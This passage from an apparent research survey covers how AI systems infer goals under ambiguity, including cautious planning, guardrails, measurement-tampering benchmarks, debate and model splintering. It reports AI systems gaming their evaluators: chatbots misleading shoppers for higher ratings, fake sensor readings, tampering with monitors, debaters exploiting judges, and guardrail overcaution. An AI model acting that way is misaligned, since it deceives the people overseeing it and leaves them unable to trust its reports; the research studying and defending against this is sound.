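*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that would choose the second question. For each possible question, the method identifies the reward functions that would remain plausible after each answer a person might give. It then estimates how closely pairs of those functions would agree, using a measure the designers choose, such as whether they rank possible behaviours in the same order. It selects the question that leaves the most agreement. In tests with a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and written language, the method was up to 85% better than maximising information at learning rewards that transferred to a new setting.

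The designers must supply behaviours that represent the conditions in which the system will work. Two reward functions that agree on those behaviours can still disagree later, so grouping them may become unsafe. Ellis and colleagues also give less importance to parts of the reward function that affect few behaviours. This reduces the number of questions in ordinary use, but it's the wrong priority if those few behaviours include a catastrophe. The measure of agreement would have to give such cases extra weight.

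Ellis and colleagues discuss an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues that does take the stakes into account. It searches for two plausible reward functions where the best plan under each scores worst under the other, and the person then chooses between the two plans. The method has to find the best plan for every reward function it considers, which is often impractical.

Grouping the rules also doesn't help a learner that allows every possible rule. For any new combination of features, the billion rules for five features fall into just two groups, but the groups are the same size and give opposite answers.

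### Acting cautiously across many goals

If a system can't narrow its hypotheses down to one, it can look for a plan that is acceptable under all of them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this to reward functions that people write by hand. Their designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt and not grass, and forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true reward function R\* would write down the function R is proportional to

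exp(β × the value, by R\*, of the behaviour that R produces in training)

where β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The training environment has no lava, so functions that penalise lava, reward it or ignore it all produce the same behaviour there. The robot therefore concludes that it doesn't know how the designer feels about lava. It draws a sample of plausible reward functions and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. If some of these heavily penalise lava, it goes around.

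In the main test, lava covered 5% of the new maps and the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward function. Both robots did worse when the squares were first sorted by a classifier that had labels only for dirt, grass and target. The robot that followed the written reward function did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make because it had to find a reward function that matched the behaviour in training and also estimate its uncertainty about that function.

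Planning for the worst case can lead to different choices depending on where each reward function puts its zero. Suppose hypothesis A rates crossing a bridge 10 points above waiting, and hypothesis B rates it 1 point below. If waiting scores zero under both, the worst score for crossing is −1 and the robot waits. If crossing scores zero instead, the worst score for waiting is −10 and the robot crosses, even though the preferences are identical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards from a reference point. In their tests, the average behaviour in training worked best as that point, but using it makes the robot prefer whatever resembles its training.

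Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest using its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes risk-averse policies as choosing actions whose rewards vary little between the sampled reward functions. Low variation isn't enough by itself, because an action that is equally terrible under every hypothesis has no variation.

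#### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a pessimistic agent can avoid disasters that its designers never described. The agent considers many models of how its actions affect the world and its rewards. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a fraction β of its total belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. It asks a mentor to act instead if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor might do considerably better.

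The proof turns hypotheses like "grue" into a safeguard. For any disaster E, consider a model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model always remains in the agent's set, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a better plan or calls the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E without precedent is at most

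(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is how probable the disaster model is compared with the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a failure rate of at most 1% requires the agent to consider models covering 99.99999% of its belief.

Unlike the learner that admits every rule, this agent doesn't stay paralysed. It asks the mentor less and less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. It can do this because it sees its rewards, which are always above zero, so it eventually rules out models that wrongly predict zero reward for harmless events. That is a large assumption for a system unsure about its goal, because the rewards it sees may be wrong. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how long learning takes, and the agent needs far too much computation to build except with very simple sets of models.

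#### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. It compares the guardrail to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If the member most worried about an action thinks it is safe enough, then it is. To exclude absurd theories, the guardrail uses a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk.

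This lets the guardrail handle two theories that fit all the data. One defines harm as something bad happening, and the other defines it as the monitoring system recording something bad. The theories agree until someone tampers with the monitor, so the guardrail checks both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 theories about the rewards in a game where an agent chooses among ten options and "explodes" if its reward gets too high. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 0.00005, but the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. They list limiting this overcaution as their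 first open problem.

Later work uses a different kind of guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a safety argument for its central component, a predictor that estimates how probable statements are given a fixed set of data. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so training does not directly favour predictors that hide dangers.

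The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If that share is one in a million and training can increase it by a factor of at most 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them for a real system.

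This protects against a predictor with a hidden goal, but not against one whose data leaves the meaning of harm ambiguous. The guarantee is relative to the best conclusions the data supports, and the paper leaves open whether those include every hazard. The paper also gives no assurance that the predictor would converge on moral truth. Basing decisions on a single probability is also less cautious than the committee approach. If a theory with a 1% probability predicts certain disaster and the others predict none, the average risk is 1%, while the committee's highest estimate is 100%.

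### When two hypotheses are opposites

The choice between these kinds of caution can decide what a system does. Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, score three plans from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Score under A | Score under B | Minimum | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −2.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.53 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.60 |

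Plan 1 has the highest average, although it is nearly worthless under B. Plan 3 has the highest minimum, but it gives up a lot under A to gain a little under B. Plan 2 is a compromise and has the highest sum of logarithms. All three methods need the hypotheses to use comparable scales, which the data may not provide.

Now replace B with the exact opposite of A, which scores each plan at 1 minus A's score. The average is then 0.5 for every plan, so it can't rank them. The minimum and the sum of logarithms both pick plan 3, because its scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are closest to the middle. Both rules would choose a plan that scored 0.5 under both hypotheses over any plan that scored higher under one of them, however much higher. If A is right, the system gives up more than half of what it could have achieved.

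This matters less for some rival goals than for others, as Armstrong's examples show. A system can easily combine making paperclips with human flourishing, because it can produce more of both, but it can't easily combine flourishing with a goal that treats extreme suffering as good. Caution works best when the rival goals mostly concern different things. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that every goal a system infers from behaviour has an opposite that is about equally simple, so a system relying only on simplicity and caution would have to compromise between the two.

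Opposite goals are much easier to tell apart by asking which of two plans is better. They disagree about every pair unless they rate both plans equally, so one reliable answer about almost any pair rules out one of the goals.

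## When people cannot judge which hypothesis is right

Every method so far ends with a person saying which hypothesis is right, and most of the experiments made that easy by using choices as clear as a coin versus a wall. People can fail at harder choices for several reasons. They may not see the difference between two situations, like an engineer reviewing code whose faults are too subtle to find. They may see a situation clearly but not foresee its consequences, like a shopper who doesn't yet know whether a television will do what the salesperson promised. Or they may know all the facts and still have no settled view. More information can help with the first two problems but not the third, and researchers have tried several ways of providing it.

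### The fake sandwich

Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI system that has to make sure someone gets lunch. Its designers might train it by putting various objects on a scale in front of a camera and labelling the readings from food as good. A person in the room might also press a button to reward the system whenever food is there. Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. The goals "put food in the room" and "make the camera, the scale and the person report food" fit the training data equally well.

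The designers could add more sensors, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would keep working as systems become more capable. They sketch an alternative in which someone puts a real sandwich in the room and the system records the resulting state of the world, G. It then scores any other state S by its distance from G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Here φ(S) is a short list of numbers that summarises S. The system chooses φ so that these numbers help it predict what it would observe after various future actions. A printed picture of a sandwich may look the same to the camera as a real one, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. The two states should therefore have different summaries, and the picture should get a lower score.

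This fails if the system can also fake its future observations. It might unplug its camera and scale and connect itself to a simulated room that always contains a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the switch, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so the summary of that state should be far from G's. If it is 10 units away and φ can change by at most 1 unit per step, the simulated room's summary must be at least 9 units from G's. This approach doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake sandwich, but it is untested.

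### Learning the evaluator's mistakes

Asking a person about the fake sandwich could make matters worse. Suppose a KWIK learner has two hypotheses, "there is food" and "the person will say there is food". They disagree about the fake, so the learner abstains and asks. The person sees what looks like a sandwich and answers "food", so the learner deletes the first hypothesis, which was correct. Any question that separates these two hypotheses will get a wrong answer, because they disagree only where the person is wrong. An engineer might misjudge just 1% of all code, but a learner comparing "the code is correct" with "the engineer will call it correct" would ask about exactly that 1%.

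Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about agents that learn from such answers. In their model, an evaluator makes a best guess about the truth, and the agent earns a reward when its answer matches that guess. They call an agent an evaluation simulator if it always gives the evaluator's answer.

Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose the agent can recognise a type of bug that the engineer misses 60% of the time. Calling the code "correct" gets a reward in 60% of these cases, and the honest answer gets one in only 40%. If the engineer instead missed 20% of these bugs at random, the honest answer would get a reward 80% of the time and would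 still be best. Occasional random mistakes therefore do much less harm than consistent ones. The theorem assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. This is a case of goal-environment ambiguity, so a training strategy that is indifferent between equally successful agents may still produce the evaluation simulator. Removing the hard cases from training therefore helps, but only by making this outcome possible rather than certain.

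The theorems concern answers to factual questions, but the same reasoning applies to a reward function learned from people's ratings. "This situation is good" and "a person would rate this situation as good" can both fit all the data.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied what a learner can do when nobody can label the hard cases. They built four text-based datasets to test whether a learner can detect measurement tampering, which means manipulating several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. Each dataset has trusted examples, which are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right, and untrusted examples, which sometimes involve tampering. The training data has no labels showing which untrusted examples were tampered with.

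One dataset contains short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" in their printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but all three checks still pass, because the vault contains a rock as hard as a diamond and the protector has altered the other two checks. Another dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target. The measurements are what an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records. Some of the fictional systems plan to forge the website instead of making the money. The other two datasets involve edited texts and functions that may pass their tests without being correct.

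A detector has to separate real positives, where the outcome is good, from fake positives, where it is bad, even though all the measurements indicate success in both cases. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

One of the best methods was to train a simple classifier on signs of failed tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond but the printed description doesn't, something has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise such inconsistencies from a network's internal representations, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering. The classifier beat the simple baselines on the vaults, the stories and the edited texts. On the functions, no method performed nearly as well as a classifier trained with the true labels.

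Daniels and colleagues later tried ACE and DivDis on the vaults and the stories. They treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled data, ignoring their measurements. ACE had to learn one classifier for "the measurements report success" and another for "the outcome is good". They set its bound on the mix rate to 10%, about the proportion of fake positives. The classifier that looks for failed tampering scored 0.985 on the vaults and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that classifier on the vaults. On the stories it scored lower than the classifier but well above the simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

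Nobody had to judge which of ACE's two classifiers was right or provide a trusted label, because tampering in these datasets only hides bad outcomes. Where the classifiers disagree, the one that reports a bad outcome must be right. The same reasoning would work for the sandwich, since the system has a reason to disguise a rock as a sandwich but not the reverse. It wouldn't work if people mistook good outcomes for bad ones about as often as bad for good.

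ACE does not need examples of failed tampering, which a sophisticated system might never leave behind. But the untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones, so its classifiers could learn to disagree based on difficulty instead of tampering. Roger and colleagues also built the tampering into the datasets, so it may be easier to detect than tampering an AI system has learned to do. The goal of keeping the diamond in the vault was also known from the start. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can detect if a known goal has been achieved, which is easier than finding out what the goal should be.

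### Showing people the consequences

A person can know exactly what an AI system did and still misjudge it, because the value of an action depends on what happens next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Developers usually train such chatbots on ratings from the end of the conversation, before customers know whether the product meets their needs. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the customer too optimistic, for example by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. As training continued, the ratings rose while the benefit to customers fell below zero.

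Liang and colleagues instead simulated what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs, and showed this to the rater first. The chatbot's claims don't influence the simulated outcome of a given purchase, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the rater expect a better result. A language model supplied the ratings for training. They then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people:

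| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings after the conversation were almost the same, so they couldn't have shown which chatbot served its customers better. Learning the outcome made the difference obvious.

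This does help people choose between two goals, pleasing the customer now and meeting their needs. However, the researchers told participants what they needed, so the outcome depended simply on whether the product had the right feature. Consequences that unfold over years would be much harder to simulate and judge. A simulation also has to include the event that reveals the difference. If nobody in it bites into the fake sandwich, the fake will still get a good rating. And if the system being trained also runs the simulation and has a hidden goal, it might have a reason to distort the results.

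### Putting the hypotheses into words

A person who cannot recognise the fake sandwich may still find it easy to choose between the two goals when they are described in words. Nobody who wants lunch would prefer "make the camera, the scale and the person report food" to "put food in the room". A hypothetical question can also state the hidden fact: "If the object is a rock, but everyone in the room thinks it is a sandwich, does it count as lunch?"

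Whoever makes up the situation decides what is in it, so the person can answer a question about the goal without first settling the facts. The rival hypothesis "someone who read the description would approve" remains, but it differs from the intended goal only if the description leaves out something important or the reader misjudges it. The learner must also connect the word "rock" in the description with the disguised rocks it may encounter later, a problem that Taylor and colleagues tried to solve with φ.

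Descriptions of the hypotheses that DivDis and ACE learn can be wrong too. If a program describes a network as detecting "food" when it really detects "things that look like food", a person who relies on the description will confidently choose the wrong hypothesis.

After a system acts, the person needs a trustworthy account of what it did. Taylor and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a system should produce a report with each action. For example, a system that writes a novel could list the books it copied from. Without that list, even a reader who is cleverer than the system might miss the plagiarism, because copying is easier than detecting a copy. The list would let them compare the novel with its sources. Training would have to reward the system for exposing faults in its own work, and the designers would have to decide what the reports should cover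 without knowing which faults to expect.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

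Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the debate group improved significantly, but it started lower, and with only about a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 sessions of each type on claims about COVID-19 and found that debate led to significantly higher accuracy than a single adviser. The benefit was largest for people whose views already matched the scientific consensus.

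When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Debate can also be part of training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as Theorem 5.1 would suggest. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

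But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it also made it harder for the critic to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

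All these experiments used questions with correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with a language model as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand. This supports the idea that sincere debaters have an advantage, but a model can sincerely prefer a goal that its designers don't want. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study couldn't measure whether debate led to better judgements.

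So far, the evidence shows that debate can help people check facts. This is useful for choosing between goals when the choice depends on a disputed fact, such as whether a plan would harm anyone. There is much less evidence that debate helps people work out which goal they meant.

### The cost of asking

Poorly chosen questions waste people's attention, and people who lose interest make mistakes. One careless answer can make a KWIK learner delete the correct hypothesis. If a person answers 5% of questions wrongly at random, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is only 36%. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer raises it to 86%, but requires 60 answers. This works only if their mistakes are independent, so adding more voters won't help if the fake sandwich fools everyone.

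Carro and colleagues (2026) got their best results from people by combining several judgements. Votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. When three copies of the same language model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Collecting answers separately therefore seems better than making judges agree.

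People can also abstain when they are unsure. After a debate, judgements that participants made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so a learner that relied on them would have to ask several times as many questions, and a quarter of the answers it kept would still be wrong.

The way a system asks a question can also influence the answer. In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues told the debating models about the judge's supposed views and let them choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, even when they had favoured the other side beforehand. A system that words its questions to win approval could similarly reinforce whatever a person already thinks. The judge in the study also significantly favoured whichever debater spoke second. Researchers can correct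 for this by having both sides write at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders, but that won't help if both sides leave out the same important fact.

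## Model splintering: concepts that fail under a new model of the world

People can become unsure how to apply a familiar concept when the world changes or they learn more about it. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This was easy to check, and the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain, came with it. But a police AI that had learned this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The usual definition is now brain death, and people would have to change it again if doctors learned to repair dead brains.

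Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for this kind of breakdown in 2020. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike. It predicts that one mole of any gas in a one-litre tank at 27°C has a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. The more accurate van der Waals equation accounts for the size of a gas's molecules and the attraction between them. It predicts 25.2 atmospheres for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide, so a single category now divides by type of gas.

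This can make a goal ambiguous. Suppose a machine's job is to fill these tanks properly, and every tank its designers approved held one mole at 24.6 atmospheres. "Put in one mole" and "fill to 24.6 atmospheres" are the same goal under the ideal gas law, but under the van der Waals equation, no tank of carbon dioxide at 27°C can satisfy both.

Value terms can splinter in the same way. "Honour" has meant reputation, chastity, personal integrity, a right to precedence and a readiness to take revenge, among other things. Armstrong thinks most people in cultures built around honour would have felt strongly that honour was a single, well-defined thing. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, and asks how Homer should have told it to extend the concept. Using modern concepts instead wouldn't solve the problem, because those will splinter too.

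Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman later separated four terms that they had been using loosely:

| | Any concept | A value, goal or reward function |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks down under a new model | Model splintering | Value splintering, or reward splintering |
| Someone extends it to the new model | Concept extrapolation | Value extrapolation |

Armstrong told AXRP that an AI system needs to extend only the concepts closely related to what people value.

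### The formal definition

Armstrong describes a model as

M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as pressure and temperature, along with the values each can take. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q gives probabilities, such as how likely a certain pressure is given the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Temperature and the frequency of light are both positive numbers in this notation, so they differ only in how Q relates them to other features.

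A model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same environments and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A function q links the two models by discarding the details that M\* adds. For example, it maps both "one mole of helium" and "one mole of carbon dioxide" to "one mole of gas".

Now let R be a reward function that uses the old features. A refactoring of R is a reward function R\* that uses the new features and satisfies

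R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

for every new environment e\* that corresponds to an old one. The equation places no limits on R\* in environments that the old model didn't cover. A natural refactoring only has to satisfy the equation approximately, but it must also be simple to express in terms of the new features. The new model splinters R if there isn't a unique natural refactoring. This usually means that there are several and they disagree, though there may also be none.

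### Bleggs and rubes

Armstrong's main example uses two kinds of object that Yudkowsky invented. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose a bin holds 60 rubes and 40 bleggs, and a robot's reward is the number of red objects in the bin, so its reward is 60.

The robot then learns about texture, shape, glow and contents. Counting the smooth objects also gives 60, as does counting the cubes, the dark objects or the ones with palladium. So does any weighted sum of these counts whose weights add up to 1, even if red has a negative weight:

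| Reward for each object | Rube | Blegg | Red, dark, furry cube with palladium | Red, dark, furry egg with vanadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains palladium | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The new features don't splinter the reward as long as every object is an ordinary rube or blegg, because all the refactorings assign the same reward. Even with the last one, if the robot can see only that an object is red, it can infer from its model that the object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, so it still expects a reward of 1.

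The reward splinters when a furry red cube arrives. The total is now 61 if the robot counts red objects, 60 if it counts smooth ones and 60.5 under the last rule. The rules split differently on the egg in the final column, which appears in the slides for Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models*. Its colour and glow favour "rube", while its texture, shape and contents favour "blegg".

If refactorings didn't have to be natural, every refinement would splinter every reward. Even when another ordinary rube arrives, "count the red objects" and "count the red objects except the new one" give different totals. This is the problem of "grue" again, and Armstrong responds by requiring simplicity. But the intended rule may contain an exception. One reader of his proposal imagined that the factory keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave those two alone,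 but the definition treats a rule that excludes two particular objects as unnatural.

### How refactoring in stages can hide an ambiguity

A system that updates its reward function one step at a time can miss an ambiguity. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, but later the robot encounters 30 red cubes, 20 red eggs, 10 blue cubes and 40 blue eggs. If it goes straight from the training model to one with both colour and shape, it finds two natural ways to refactor its reward function. Counting red objects gives 50 and counting cubes gives 40, so it can detect the ambiguity.

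Now suppose the robot notices only colour at first. It moves to the new objects with "count the red ones" as its reward, which has just one natural extension because colour is its only feature. When it then learns about shape, its reward already clearly concerns colour, even for red eggs and blue cubes, so again there is just one natural refactoring. Neither step reveals any ambiguity, even though the training data never showed that colour mattered more than shape.

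Armstrong concludes that a system should compare each new model directly with its model of the training environment. To do this, the system has to keep its original training examples, not just the reward function it learned from them. Franklin and colleagues consider continual retraining during deployment essential for extending concepts, but if each round starts from the previous round's reward function, it could settle an ambiguity by accident and leave no sign that it had existed.

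### Splintering and distribution shift

Armstrong originally presented splintering as a more general way to describe the problems caused by distribution shift. Koen Holtman objected that the two are only weakly related. He described a classifier that is trained to distinguish cats from dogs on pictures of black cats and white dogs, and so learns to rely on colour. When it then receives pictures of white cats and black dogs, they are outside its training distribution, but it still uses the same features and probabilities. Holtman suggested that a learning system causes its own splintering by changing its features, whereas distribution shift happens to it.

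Armstrong asked why the difference between distribution shift and model splintering mattered, since ideas for dealing with one might work for the other. Holtman replied that it matters for prevention. Developers can deal with distribution shift by controlling a system's surroundings or detecting changes in them, but to prevent splintering they may need to restrict how the system revises its model. He agreed that once either problem has occurred, the remedies may be much the same.

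Both points seem right. Under Armstrong's definition, a model that keeps its features and covers more environments is still a refinement, so the white cats count as splintering. In the AXRP interview, he described a continuum from a car in a new colour to a complete change in someone's picture of reality. But a system can also discover a new feature without meeting any new situations. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a follow-up to the original proposal, describes an AI system rewarded when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". The system later learns to recognise smiles, goes back through its old data, and finds that smiles and clicks almost always occurred together, so the reward could have been for either.

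The follow-up says that at this stage a feature has splintered but the reward hasn't, because whatever produces more clicks also produces more smiles. The reward splinters when the system encounters people who smile but leave before answering, or bored people who click at random. DivDis and ACE look for this second stage, since they need unlabelled examples in which the features conflict. Detecting the first stage would give an earlier warning.

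Holtman also pointed out that most neural networks never change their set of input features. All their learning takes place in what Armstrong calls Q. Anyone applying the formalism to such a network has to decide what counts as one of its features, and different choices could lead to different conclusions about whether a reward has splintered.

### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent replaces the ontology that its goal refers to. For example, an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all.

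One way to avoid splintering is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which remain part of every model. Holtman recommended something similar, and said that many machine-learning designs already do this. De Blanc rejected defining the goal this way because designers care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. In the fake sandwich example, the camera and the scale register food that isn't there. Using sensor readings avoids splintering by choosing one of the rival goals in advance, and that goal may well be the wrong one.

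De Blanc instead translated the goal. If U is a utility function, which scores the states in the old ontology, and φ maps new states to old ones, then the new utility of a state s is

U(φ(s))

The map can give a probability for each old state. De Blanc's program looks for a map in each direction that lets either model stand in for the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as using the original model directly.

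He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs was:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 50% each |
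| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal therefore becomes standing on square 5, the natural answer. De Blanc also mentions a reading in which the agent should stop on square 4 because the corridor is longer than it expected. He considers this reading a stretch, but "stand at the right-hand end" and "stand three steps from the left-hand end" pick out the same square in the old corridor and different squares in the new one.

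The translation doesn't reveal this ambiguity, because it produces a single new utility function. Suppose the original goal was to stand on the third square. The map would give square 4 a utility of 1 and square 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent would go to square 4. A person who meant "two steps from the left" would want it on square 3. Armstrong's definition would treat the two readings as rival refactorings, which gives the system a reason to ask which one the person meant.

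De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Armstrong's approach also differs in focusing on the step from one imperfect model to the next. An idealised agent that considers every possible program as a model of the world could move from classical to quantum physics by adjusting the programs' probabilities. It adjusts them after every observation, so it would have no signal that this change was a time to reconsider its goal.

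### What makes a refactoring natural?

Armstrong's definition uses "simple" and "natural" without fully defining them. He acknowledges this and suggests measuring degrees of splintering instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. As with "grue", how simple a rule looks depends on which features the system already has. Without a definite standard, two researchers could apply the formalism to the same robot and disagree about whether its reward has splintered.

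In his slides, Armstrong also says that the mathematical framework doesn't handle features well and leaves out improvements to Q, so transitions between models are "not so easy to understand". He told AXRP that it is easy to construct toy examples where extending a concept works and others where it fails. He was confident from the formalism that even very strange changes of ontology can be described in one language, but he didn't know whether the formalism would be useful for anything except thinking about the problem.

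Later work offers more exact definitions of translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a function λ that assigns a list of numbers, one for each feature. A linear translation from a second ontology λ̂ is a linear function Ψ for which

Ψ(λ̂(x)) = λ(x)

for every x. This makes it clear what counts as a translation, but there may be more than one. If x ranges only over ordinary rubes and bleggs, Ψ can obtain the old feature "red" from either the new feature "red" or the new feature "cube".

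Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Their example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to the same temperature throughout. The concept has to meet two requirements:

- Any one part of the gas is enough to work out the temperature.
- Once the temperature is known, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the details of another.

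They prove that if two agents make the same predictions about the parts, and each agent's concepts fully explain how the parts are related, then one agent's concept that meets both requirements can be worked out from the other agent's concepts. Without further assumptions, only concepts of this kind have that guarantee. A version of the result holds when the requirements are only approximately met.

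This idea of "natural" is much more precise, and it helps to explain why bleggs and rubes seem like real categories. Among ordinary objects, colour, shape or texture alone is enough to identify a rube. Once someone knows that an object is a rube, its colour provides no further information about its shape. But a furry red cube breaks the first requirement, and the theorem doesn't determine which feature we should then use to classify it.

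The approximate version can also miss rare exceptions. Suppose half of all objects are rubes, and one object in a million is a blegg that happens to be red. Knowing an object's colour then leaves an average uncertainty of only about 0.00002 bits about its category, so the concept comes very close to meeting the requirements. That is reassuring for most purposes, but not if the red blegg is the case that matters most.

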